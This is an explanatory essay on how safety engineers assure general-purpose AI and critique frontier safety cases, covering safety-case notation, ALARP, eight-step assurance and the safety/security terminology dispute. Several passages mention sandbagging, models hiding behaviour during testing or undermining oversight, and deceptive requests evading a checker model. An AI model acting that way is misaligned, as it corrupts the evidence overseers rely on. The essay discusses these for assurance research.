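# How safety engineers propose to assure general-purpose AI, and what they criticise in frontier safety cases

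## What is a safety case, and who is arguing about it?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. British nuclear operators have written safety cases since 1965, and engineers now write them for railways, oil platforms, military aircraft and self-driving cars. In 2024, researchers concerned about the dangers of advanced AI began to sketch them for general-purpose AI models (models built without a fixed final use, such as large language models). A frontier safety case is a safety case for a highly capable general-purpose model, and it usually addresses catastrophic harm. Engineers from the older industries have criticised these sketches and proposed their own methods.

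### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety engineers use a few terms in fixed senses, which an insulin pump can illustrate. An insulin pump is a kind of infusion pump, a device that pushes fluid into a patient's body at a controlled rate. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, already recommends under its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* that manufacturers of these pumps present their safety information as an argument of the kind described here.

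Harm is injury or damage, such as a coma caused by too much insulin. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the steps that lead to harm using the vocabulary of ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause it. For example, a reservoir of insulin with a motor that could empty it too fast is a hazard, and a software fault that keeps the motor running is a hazardous event. Risk combines the probability that the harm occurs with its severity, so frequent needle blockages that the patient notices within minutes may carry less risk than a rare overdose.

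Engineers try to remove a hazard before they try to manage it. The pump's maker cannot remove the insulin, because the patient needs it, but can reduce the probability of an overdose, its severity, or both. A smaller reservoir limits the worst possible dose. An independent flow sensor can stop a runaway motor. Suppose, with invented figures, that the unprotected pump would give a dangerous overdose once in 10,000 years of use and that the sensor prevents 99 in every 100 of these. The remaining risk, one overdose in a million years of use, is called the residual risk. A named party, the risk owner or duty holder, has to decide whether to accept it or spend more to reduce it.

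British regulation requires risks to be reduced until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The risk owner may stop when the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement it brings. Because the disproportion must be gross, a second sensor still has to be added to the pump if it costs somewhat more than its benefit seems to be worth, but not if it makes the pump too heavy to wear.

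### From rules to arguments

Both communities cite a definition from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute (until February 2025 the AI Safety Institute), quotes it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case that a system is safe" for one application in one environment. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes the same standard as requiring the system to be "acceptably safe". The word "acceptably" acknowledges residual risk, which the pump will always have. The limit to one application and one environment is equally important. A safety case for adults who wear the pump at home does not cover premature babies in intensive care, even if the hardware is identical.

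Safety cases grew out of a change in how British regulators worked. Assurance had traditionally meant compliance with design rules. A regulator might require every pump maker to fit a certain valve, and a maker who fitted it had complied, whether or not the valve dealt with the dangers of that particular pump. The nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to a 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, in north-west England, as part of a move to goal-based regulation. Under this approach, the regulator sets a goal (say, that the pump's risk of overdose is as low as reasonably practicable), and the developer chooses how to meet it and has to show that the chosen means work. The reasons, according to Habli and colleagues, are that developers and operators know their systems best and that prescriptive rules lag behind the technology in a fast-moving industry.

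The burden of proof moves too. A reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the argument convinces.

Other British industries adopted safety cases after disasters of their own. The railways did so after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988, and offshore oil and gas did so after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. The latest sector is high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Habli and colleagues concede that these industries chose the method more because it looked sensible than because anyone had conclusive evidence that it worked.

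### One argument in two notations

A safety case for a real system can run to hundreds of pages, so engineers show the main structure of its argument in a diagram. Researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) for this purpose in the early 1990s. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of engineers, maintains the current definition of GSN, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The example below keeps the top of one of the standard's examples, for a hypothetical insulin pump, and adds an invented lower half.

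- **Goal** (a rectangle): the insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use.
  - **Context** (attached at the side): definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use"; the pump's design documents.
  - **Strategy** (a parallelogram): argue over each credible hazard in turn.
    - **Context**: the list of credible hazards.
    - **Assumption** (an oval marked A): the list leaves out no credible hazard.
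    - **Goal**: the risk of an overdose is as low as reasonably practicable.
      - **Solution** (a circle): the fault tree for overdose, a diagram of the failures that could combine to cause one.
      - **Solution**: the test report for the flow sensor.
    - **Goal**: the risk of a missed dose is as low as reasonably practicable.
      - A hollow diamond under this rectangle tells the reader that the author has not yet developed the line of argument.

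"Goal" here means a claim, and "solution" means a reference to a piece of evidence. Solid-headed arrows run down from each goal or strategy to whatever supports it. Hollow-headed arrows run sideways to the context, assumptions and justifications. A justification, drawn as an oval marked J, gives the author's reason for a choice of wording or approach.

The other common notation is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which the British safety consultancy Adelard developed. As Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* explains, a claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, an argument describes the approach that links a claim to its support, and evidence points to a document. The same pump in CAE looks like this:

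- **Claim**: the insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use. (The definitions go inside the claim's own text.)
  - **Argument**: divide the claim by credible hazard.
    - **Side-claim**: the list of hazards leaves out no credible hazard.
      - **Evidence**: an independent review of the hazard analysis.
    - **Claim**: the risk of an overdose is as low as reasonably practicable.
      - **Evidence**: the fault tree and the sensor test report.
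    - **Claim**: the risk of a missed dose is as low as reasonably practicable.

CAE has fewer symbols than GSN, and Adelard allows an author to leave out the argument node where the step is obvious. The two notations also usually handle assumptions differently, as the hazard list shows. A GSN assumption is by definition unsupported, so an author who wants to defend one has to redraw it as a goal. In CAE, a side-claim attached to the argument step states the condition under which that step works, and the author can support it with evidence. The notations have few other differences, and the Ministry of Defence's guidance in ASEMS Online's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* treats GSN and trees of claims as similar techniques.

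SCSC points out that neither notation makes an argument true. The diagram helps a reviewer identify the exact part of the argument they doubt. In SCSC's example, someone might object that a patient has altered the pump, so it no longer matches the design documents the argument relies on. The argument's author replies that nobody has reported such tampering and that the pump's internal checks would probably reveal it. A defeater is a specific doubt like this one that would undermine a claim, a step or a piece of evidence if it proved true.

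### The engineers

York is still the largest presence in the debate. Ibrahim Habli, Richard Hawkins, John McDermid and their colleagues work at the university's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which has published methods for autonomous systems (SACE) and machine-learning components (AMLAS). Their BIG argument of 2025 extends this work to systems built on general-purpose models. Feakins and colleagues, also at York, wrote the most direct critique of frontier safety cases. They complain that AI researchers borrowed the safety case's name and reputation but left out much of the method that earned that reputation.

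Robin Bloomfield, of Adelard and City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the Californian research institute SRI, have backgrounds in assuring critical software. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they say the purpose of an assurance case is to provide justifiable confidence that its top claim is true. "Assurance case" is a wider term than "safety case" and also covers security and other properties. In a short guide written with Bloomfield, Rushby (2024) describes Assurance 2.0 as CAE (claims, arguments, evidence) with two additions, theories and defeaters.

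Automotive safety engineers form a third group. They have worked with learned components for years, since a self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians with a neural network. Their established standard, ISO 26262, uses integrity levels: a risk assessment sets the level that a part of the car must reach, and the engineers then work out how to reach it. Mistakes can be fatal, as in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona.

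### The frontier templates of 2024

The frontier side of the debate dates largely from 2024. In March of that year, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed a framework in *Safety Cases* (2024) for arguing that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, by which they mean harm on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They divided the possible arguments into four families.

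In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The maker of a pump could argue this way if the reservoir never held a dangerous dose. In a control argument, the developer claims that restrictions around the model, such as monitoring, would prevent a catastrophe even if the model or its users tried to cause one. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could do great damage but claims that it reliably behaves well. The developer has to show that the model behaves well across many tests and that this good behaviour will last. Clymer and colleagues see two obstacles to showing that it will last. Conditions in use may differ from those in the tests, and a rare input that no tester tried may trigger catastrophic behaviour. Deference arguments are for a more distant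 future, when AI advisers can judge the safety of other AI systems at least as reliably as human decision-makers can.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe a safety case as containing objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope, and discuss how companies and regulators could use one. Their example sketch covers a model available to anyone with a free online account. The scope allows for one year of expected improvement in the prompts and software that people build around the model, and for a certain amount of extra training. Beyond those limits, the developer has to write a new safety case.

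The sketch also treats risk as unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or higher. Clymer and colleagues had offered 0.1% over a period of deployment as their example. If that period is a year, their figure is ten thousand times higher. Both figures were only illustrations, but a gap that large suggests there was little agreement on what "acceptably safe" should mean for a frontier model.

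Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) declined to give a number in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, arguing that nobody could yet evaluate one reliably. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI wrote the template together. It sets out an inability argument about cyberattacks in CAE notation, and they say it was influenced by earlier templates for autonomous vehicles by Bloomfield and others. The chain from the top claim to the test result runs as follows.

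1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it. Above this sits a claim about safety as a whole, which also covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control and which the authors leave out of scope.
2. Cyber risk divides into conventional attacks and novel ones. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the developer relies on monitoring after release and a protocol for taking the model offline. The rest of the chain concerns conventional attacks.
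3. Conventional attacks divide into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the example, the model must not raise a technically literate non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
4. Evaluators cannot test this on a real power station, so they substitute proxy tasks: exercises in which the solver has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. The claim becomes that the model does not lift the non-expert's performance on these exercises to the apprentice's level.
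5. The developer specifies how to measure this: fully automated tests, automated tests with human oversight, or experiments in which people attempt the exercises with the model's help.
6. In each set-up, the score stays below the threshold. The evidence is the test report, preferably with an independent review.

Read from the bottom up, the chain starts with the model's low score, which is easy to check, and ends at a claim that is harder to check. The score shows only that the model failed some exercises, so the argument also depends on the side-claims. The exercises have to predict success against real targets, and the threshold has to match what a real apprentice can do. The evaluators also have to draw out the model's full ability by giving it tools, searching for good prompts and training it further on the task. Finally, the model must not be sandbagging, that is, deliberately underperforming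 on the test. In 2024 the authors thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this.

Goemans and colleagues attach defeaters (reasons a claim might fail) to several of these points. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly, so they suggest having outsiders validate the tasks. A hostile state may hold private data that would train the model better than the evaluators could, and they suggest cautious thresholds as a partial answer. They assume other side-claims without arguing for them, for instance that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important ways a test can understate the model's ability. They call uncertainty about completeness (whether anyone has found all the relevant risk models, and how many test set-ups are enough) perhaps the core challenge for frontier safety cases.

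An inability argument also works only while the model lacks the dangerous capability. In 2024, AISI held that capability tests were enough for the models of that time, because they could not yet cause certain severe harms, such as irreversible loss of human control. It planned its own sketches for stronger models. Once a model succeeds at the test tasks, the developer needs a different kind of argument. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move from inability arguments to control, then to trustworthiness, and eventually to deference as models became more powerful.

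## How much of ordinary safety engineering can be applied to a model with no fixed use?

The 2024 templates begin with a model and what it can do, whereas safety engineers normally begin with where a system will be used, and most of their later work depends on knowing that. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) divided that work into eight steps and asked how many a developer could complete for a general-purpose model, which they call a foundation model. They had presented the paper in November 2024 at AISI's Berkeley conference on frontier safety frameworks (the documents in which AI companies set out how they will manage severe risks).

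### Eight steps to a safe autopilot

Their example of the ordinary process is an aircraft's autopilot.

1. Environment. The engineers describe the world in which the autopilot will work: the aircraft and its aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how often each one fails, and the people involved. Those people are trained pilots, not members of the public.
2. System requirements. They state what the autopilot has to achieve in that world, but not how. In altitude-hold mode, for instance, it must keep the aircraft within a certain range of heights.
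3. Hazard analysis. They look for circumstances in which the environment and the requirements together could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down when nobody has commanded it.
4. Safety requirements. They limit what the autopilot may do and how often it may fail. One such limit is that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. Requirements validation. They check that the safety requirements eliminate or reduce every hazard. A remedy can bring hazards of its own: if they add a fire-suppression system to the electronics bay, they have to ask what happens when that system fails. They go round again until nothing new turns up.
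6. System specification. They describe how the autopilot will work. If the designers notice a new danger at this stage, they report it and the validation starts again.
7. Implementation and verification. They build the autopilot and show that it meets the safety requirements. They can do this before flight, by testing or proof, or during flight, with a guard (a separate, simpler component that checks or limits what another component does).
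8. Assurance case. They argue that their work on the other steps justifies confidence in the top safety claim, and someone decides on that basis whether the aircraft may enter service.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure at step 7, verification. The industry verifies its software by fairly elementary methods, mainly code review, testing and static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it). These are slow and expensive, but engineers know how to apply them. Bloomfield and Rushby say that modern failures have come from step 5, sometimes because of mistakes in steps 1 to 4. They cite no figures, and the claim is plausible only for accidents caused by the aircraft's own systems. Their example is the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in which flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from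 one sensor. The engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and the dangers of a single sensor fault.

### The same steps for a general-purpose model

The developer of a general-purpose model is badly placed to carry out steps 1 to 5, the same steps where aviation has had its failures. Suppose a company trains a large language model that one customer will use to plan voyages for unmanned ships, another to summarise patients' notes, and a third to write birthday poems. The company has no single environment to describe (step 1). Any requirement that covers all three uses, such as "give a helpful answer", is too general to specify the model's effect on the world (step 2). Hazards are hard to analyse because they depend on the use. A line missing from a poem only spoils the poem, but a line missing from a voyage plan or a patient summary could leave out a reef or an allergy. Without a list of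 hazards, the company cannot say how rarely the model must fail (step 4) or check that its limits cover every danger (step 5). Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that application developers have to do this work. The model's developer can help by finding out which general claims about the model would be most useful to them.

Steps 6 and 7 stall for a different reason, which applies to every learned component, even one with a single job. Engineers verify ordinary software by understanding how it works in every circumstance. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, since its behaviour comes from training and not from a written design. Evaluators therefore test it from the outside, with random inputs, robustness checks and red-teaming (in which experts try to provoke bad behaviour). Bloomfield and Rushby say these methods provide very low confidence. A carmaker has the same problem with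 a pedestrian detector, but can still work through steps 1 to 5 because it knows the detector will be used on roads. Developers of a general-purpose model face both problems, which carry over to any assurance case written for the model in step 8.

Feakins and colleagues are more hopeful about how much carries over. They think a frontier developer could keep a hazard log (a running record of each hazard and the actions for dealing with it), document the residual risk it accepts, and reason qualitatively about how likely a danger is. They expect difficulty applying many quantitative methods and formal methods, in which engineers prove mathematically that software meets its specification. They also consider setting detailed safety requirements one of the most significant challenges, because engineers in other fields derive these from regulations and industry standards, which frontier AI does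 not yet have.

Even a familiar fault is hard to classify as a hazard without a context. Goal misspecification occurs when the goal a developer trains into a model differs from the one the developer intended. Feakins and colleagues ask whether this becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, or only when the model is also superintelligent and scheming, and who decides. They also point out that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity seems infinite, and so does the risk. They respond with the ALARP principle (as low as reasonably practicable), but this may not help. If the severity really were infinite, no safety measure would be grossly disproportionate, and the developer could never stop adding more.

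In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues described "Guaranteed Safe AI", a family of approaches that does aim for the rigour of aviation. ARIA, a British public research funder, runs an associated programme. The proposal has three parts: a world model, which describes the environment; a formal safety specification, which states precisely what the AI system may and may not do; and a verifier, which establishes that the system complies. Bloomfield and Rushby match these to steps 1, 4 and 7. They allow that the other steps may be implicit, but want them made explicit because they consider hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case (steps 3, 5 and 8) the most important and failure-prone. For example, a verifier might have proved that the 737 MAX's software met its requirements, but the aircraft would still have crashed because the requirements did not deal with the faulty sensor.

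A developer that does not know the eventual use could also assume the worst. Nuclear engineers do something similar with "design basis events", such as the largest credible tsunami or the biggest object that might crash into the reactor building. If the plant survives these, it should survive anything milder. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is roughly what frontier developers do when they concentrate on hostile users and catastrophic harm, but object that nobody has explained how those dangers were chosen. Engineers can also rank tsunamis by height, whereas AI misuse varies in so many ways that a list of worst cases may leave large gaps. They would prefer developers to pick a range of representative applications, including everyday ones, and take each through the eight steps.

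### Three ways for AI assurance to go wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby fear that AI assurance may address the wrong risks, that its techniques may be too weak for the risks it does address, and that it may fail to communicate its claims to the public and other stakeholders.

Bloomfield and Rushby take their evidence on the choice of risks from the interim report that scientists led by Yoshua Bengio wrote for the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. They praise its recognition that safety depends on the environment. But the scientists left out "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, for lack of time. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that companies may now use frontier models for narrow jobs instead of custom-built software, so the assessment should cover the dangers of those jobs. These include faults inside the system, such as invented facts, as well as attacks by rogue users.

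They make a similar criticism of the Seoul Commitments, a set of promises by AI companies set out in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They say the commitments focus narrowly on existential risks from malicious users of hypothetical future systems. They would add the harms that AI could cause without any malicious user when it is only fairly good. It could put people out of work by being just good enough, make those who rely on it worse at their jobs, and spread mediocre information until people stop trusting institutions.

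The criticism is right about the emphasis but somewhat overstated. In its press release on the commitments, the UK government referred to "severe risks" and gave misuse by bad actors as one example. According to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, the companies' frameworks were to consider safeguards and deployment contexts as well as capabilities. However, a parallel agreement between 27 countries, announced in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, used biological and chemical weapons as its leading examples. Neither document offers much to a hospital worried about invented facts in patients' notes.

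Bloomfield and Rushby criticise the corporate and national frameworks they examined for relying on red-teaming to find problems and on adjustments to the model, such as fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), to fix them. They compare this to a fox guarding the henhouse. When engineers of critical systems cannot trust a component, they put something else around it, such as a guard, and Bloomfield and Rushby want AI developers to do the same. They also warn against defining the system too narrowly. An AI service includes its users, who will find imaginative uses for it, and the infrastructure that distributes its updates. A faulty update can itself do damage. In 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world.

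They also want developers to plan for recovery. Some losses are tolerable if people can restore the service afterwards, but others, such as the release of secret information, are permanent. Developers should scrutinise the decision to deploy in the same way, so that they know how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether it could be reversed.

Bloomfield and Rushby worry about how safety is communicated to the people a system affects. A customer who deploys a model needs to know why it is safe, in what environment, and how to use it so that it stays safe. Assurance cases are often too long for this, so they expect evaluators to supply a short summary, which they call a sentencing statement. They also suggest publishing counter-cases, which argue that the system is not safe, so that people who disagree about the risks can see where they disagree.

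### Upstream and downstream safety

Part of the problem is that two groups use the term "AI safety" for different work. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish upstream safety, which is work on a model's general capabilities before anyone has fixed its use, from downstream safety, which is work on a system in its place of use. They illustrate the downstream view with a humanoid robot. Its safety case for a care home would have little in common with its safety case for a factory. In a care home, the robot may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

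Their comparison of the two kinds of work comes to this:

| | Downstream safety | Upstream safety |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying idea | Trace how faults lead to failures and failures to harm | Measure what a model can do and shape how later versions develop |
| How people find risks | Identify hazards, with their causes and effects, in one application | Assess the level of capability and its possible effect on society |
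| How they control risks | Mainly through architecture: backups, diverse designs, critical components built to a high standard | Mainly through testing, red-teaming, monitoring and improvement of the model, with filters on its use |
| What the other side could take from it | Assessment in context; avoidance of single points of failure | Understanding of capabilities; evaluation that continues as the model changes |

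McDermid and colleagues also find a resemblance between car safety and the upstream evaluation of AI models. Car engineers have learned to ask whether a system is safe when it works exactly as intended, since a self-driving car can misread a road even when all its parts are working. Upstream evaluators ask much the same about a model, which can give correct instructions for making a bomb without malfunctioning.

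Upstream developers could learn most from downstream work on common-cause failures, in which several safeguards fail together for the same reason. A developer may use one model to check another and count the checker as a separate layer of protection. If the developer trained both on the same data, they are likely to share limitations, and a deceptive request that works on one may work on both. McDermid and colleagues raise this doubt about deference arguments in particular, which rely on an AI adviser's assessment that another AI system is safe.

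They also point out that downstream engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation, while evaluators were reporting that attackers got past models' safeguards in tens of percent of attempts. Whether that success rate is acceptable depends on what the model is for, which the frameworks they reviewed mostly did not specify.

The most useful thing downstream engineers could take from AI research would be a list of the ways general-purpose models tend to go wrong. They could use it in a method they already have, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, a team takes something the system is meant to deliver and asks what would happen if it did not arrive, arrived when it was not wanted, arrived in excess, or was something else. McDermid and colleagues would add "deviation classes" from AI research to these prompts. One is distributional shift, where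 a model meets conditions unlike those it was trained in. A team assessing a self-driving car would ask whether moving from French to German roads could put the car on a dangerous path. It would then ask whether the two countries use different signs, whether the same sign means the same thing in both, and whether it is the same size, which affects how far away the car can detect it.

McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that the idea is speculative. A deviation is much harder to define for a model with no fixed job than for a pump with one. They add that engineers do most safety analysis by hand, which will not be possible at the scale and speed of general-purpose AI. They suggest that AI might search for the deviations instead, but this proposal needs the same check for shared blind spots that they recommend to others.

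The link between upstream and downstream work depends on how an application comes about. If a company adapts a general-purpose model for one purpose, such as planning voyages, the upstream findings are used in the downstream analysis. A company that trains a smaller system from scratch has no upstream findings to use. Members of the public may also use the general-purpose model directly. This is the awkward case for Bloomfield and Rushby, because they leave steps 1 to 5 to the application developer, and direct use doesn't involve one.

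McDermid and colleagues propose regulation as a partial answer. A maritime agency would oversee AI that plans voyages, but it has neither the legal power nor the staff to consider dangers outside shipping. National AI regulators could therefore take on direct uses, such as attempts to influence elections, and dangers that cross sectors, such as a failure that affects the booking systems of every form of transport at once. On this view, upstream safety contributes to downstream safety but also matters in its own right.

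### Does safety belong to the system or to the model?

Bloomfield and Rushby hold that safety is always a property of a system in an environment, because the environment is where the hazards are. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. It certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. Software should still be well made, just as the metal in a component should be good, but neither is enough to make an aircraft safe. They say that much of the discussion of AI assurance is about this general kind of quality.

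The FAA certifies aircraft engines even though an engine, like an AI model, is not a complete system. It can do so because an engine has one job and a known range of conditions. This practice supports a weaker conclusion than they draw from it. It seems to show that a regulator can judge a component by itself if the component's use is sufficiently bounded, and a general-purpose model's use is not.

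Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended a similar thesis in *AI safety is not a model property*. They concluded that red-teaming before release, restrictions on open models and legal thresholds based on computing power could have only limited effect, because all three are based on the idea that safety is a property of the model. They allowed for "a few exceptions". More recently, *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe et al., 2026) took the same position.

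*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system or its deployment, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. This is compatible with much of what Bloomfield and Rushby say. Even if every hazard lies in the environment, there can be reason to change the model, because a company that releases a model for anyone to download can't control the environments where it is used.

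The harder challenge to the system view is that some capabilities may be dangerous almost anywhere. The York engineers differ on this. Feakins and colleagues call frontier AI safety-critical only "in some deployment contexts". McDermid and colleagues considered the capabilities that Google DeepMind monitors under its safety framework, including a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself. They replied that nobody could assess the risk without knowing the application, since the extra copies might be producing pictures of cats or searching for signs of cancer.

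But McDermid and colleagues also suggest that the dangers on Google DeepMind's list are best thought of as what aviation engineers call "particular risks", meaning failures whose consequences spread unusually far. An engine that bursts, for example, can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines as well as losing thrust. An ability to speed up AI research could also be a common cause of the list's other dangers, which concern autonomy, biological weapons and cyberattacks.

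In the BIG argument, Habli and colleagues keep the principle that safety depends on context, but concede that some general-purpose capabilities are "concerning regardless of the specific context". Their examples are hiding behaviour during testing and undermining oversight. Unlike the ability to run more copies, these capabilities make the safety evidence itself unreliable. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the hospital's safety case and the shipping company's both rest on misleading results, however carefully each organisation has described its environment.

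Habli and colleagues would not call such a model unsafe before they knew its use. They would have developers ensure, "with high confidence", that it does not behave in these ways, and assess the safety risk once someone has decided where it will be used. This avoids the difficulty with steps 1 to 5, since developers can look for deception without knowing the application. The difficulty with steps 6 and 7 remains, because developers still have to establish what a learned model will do, mostly by testing it from the outside, and such testing is most likely to miss a model that hides its behaviour during tests.

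## Which words do the two communities use differently, and does it matter?

Engineers and AI researchers can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is safe, because they define words differently. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that "safety", "security", "hazard", "confidence", "risk" and "model" have specific meanings that vary between communities. Most of these differences do little harm once someone points them out. Differences over "risk" do more harm, because readers easily mistake a statement about what a model can do for a statement about how likely it is to hurt anyone.

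### Safety and security

Safety engineers traditionally call a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from this definition in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* and argue that the word has since spread to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and existential risk, and to milder harms, such as damage to mental wellbeing. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who traced how "bullying" came to include the shunning of adults at work. They do not judge whether the change is good or bad overall. Existential risk is an odd example of a new kind of harm, since death has always been central to the old definition. The new part seems to be how speculative the causes are.

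The two meanings of "safe" can cause trouble even when nobody misuses the word. Suppose a company calls its assistant "safe" because tests showed it won't help make a bioweapon, and sells it to a hospital that wanted to know whether it gets drug doses right.

Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, argued that swift progress was unlikely without a shared understanding of what safe use of AI means. Agreement may be hard to reach. Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025), in *Risk of What?*, describe growing pressure to extend the definition beyond physical harm, and frontier developers also differ among themselves. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the frameworks of NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains rather than only catastrophic ones. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads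 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit long concerned with existential risks from AI, offered advice that doesn't require a shared definition: people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

As a rule of thumb, Bloomfield and Rushby treat harm a system may do to its environment as a safety concern, and harm the environment may do to the system as a security concern. An insulin pump that delivers an overdose is a safety problem, while a thief who copies the patient's records from it is a security problem.

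This rule is hard to apply to general-purpose models. When a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the system harms its environment, which suggests safety, but the harm starts with a hostile person, whom security engineers normally study. Frontier developers often discuss such misuse under safety. McDermid and colleagues describe the security controls in Google DeepMind's early framework as mainly meant to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The British government, by contrast, put misuse under security when it changed "Safety" to "Security" in AISI's name and stressed national security and criminal misuse.

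Whether people call a problem "safety" or "security" affects which methods they use. A safety engineer can estimate how often a valve will stick from how often it has stuck before. But an attacker who finds a flaw will use it again on purpose, so past failure rates are a poor guide. Feakins and colleagues say that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate domains, and that a "national security safety case" would surprise safety engineers. Yet they call Anthropic's AI Safety Levels "security levels".

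### One Chinese word for both

Chinese engineers usually have only one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Zhao (2026) argues in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same") that this makes the difference hard to record in standards, requirements and review checklists. Chinese national standards for car gateways have *anquan* in their titles where the English versions have "cybersecurity". "Security-informed safety", the practice of checking how an attack could undermine a safety case, translates roughly as "*anquan*-informed *anquan*".

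Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose safety case claims a remedy for every hazardous scenario the engineers identified. An attacker might get past the signature check on software updates and install an update that changes how the car perceives its surroundings. This security threat would defeat the safety claim. If the review documents use *anquan* for both safety and security, the reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis was thorough, and not for an analysis of possible attackers or evidence that the signature check works.

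Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* for security. Chinese speakers already use *anbao* for protective security in diplomacy. Laws and standards would keep their official names, and writers would explain the new term beside them. One objection is that established usage is too entrenched to change. Zhao replies that this makes the problem more urgent, because ambiguity is harder to correct in forms and databases than in conversation.

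The paper shows that the confusion isn't limited to English, but its main example is hypothetical, and Zhao does not measure whether Chinese reviewers miss more threats. English speakers have always had both words and still disagree about which covers a criminal's use of a chatbot. A second word makes a distinction easier to record, but people still have to decide where to draw it. Even in Zhao's glossary, "AI safety" can mean either the safety of a model or the safe use of AI in a particular system, so the argument about whether safety belongs to the model or the system exists in both languages.

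### Hazards, threat models and risks

Safety engineers don't entirely agree on what a hazard is. Under the Guide 51 definition, the insulin in a pump's reservoir is a hazard. McDermid and colleagues define a hazard as a situation that could give rise to harm, such as a syringe pump set to the wrong dosage rate. The difference hardly matters for a pump, since a careful engineer will write down both the drug and the wrong dosage rate.

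The difference in wording matters more for a model that can write working attack code. Under Guide 51, that ability arguably makes the model a hazard. McDermid and colleagues say Google DeepMind's critical capability levels (thresholds at which a model may pose heightened risk without further safeguards) are "particular risks", not hazards or failure modes. Feakins and colleagues, however, call the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons a "hazardous event", although an ability is a lasting property, not an event. Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both papers.

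What people call the hazard affects which remedies they consider. A developer who records the model's ability as the hazard will naturally think of removing that ability, while an engineer who records "a criminal obtains a working attack on a hospital" may also think of vetting users, watching for attacks and helping the hospital to recover.

Feakins and colleagues suggest that "hazardous event" corresponds to what frontier researchers call a threat model, but "accident scenario" would be a closer translation. A threat model usually describes a whole route to harm, including who causes it, how, and to whom. In an attack on a power station, for example, the attacker has to get past the AI model's refusals, find a weakness, break in and avoid detection. A hazardous event is one point on that route, so an engineer who logs the whole route as a single event could overlook other places where a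 safeguard might work.

Safety engineers use "risk" to mean a combination of probability and severity, but frontier developers often use it to mean something closer to capability. OpenAI's early Preparedness Framework listed cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy among its catastrophic risks, and McDermid and colleagues comment that these can also be seen as capabilities. OpenAI rated its 2024 model o1 as low or medium risk in each category. If OpenAI had offered o1 only to ten vetted researchers, the model's capabilities would have been the same, but the risk in the engineers' sense would have been much smaller.

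The word "capability" can mislead in the opposite direction, because a highly capable system may sound reassuring to engineers who follow an approach called Safety-II. They think systems stay safe largely because capable people adapt when something unexpected happens.

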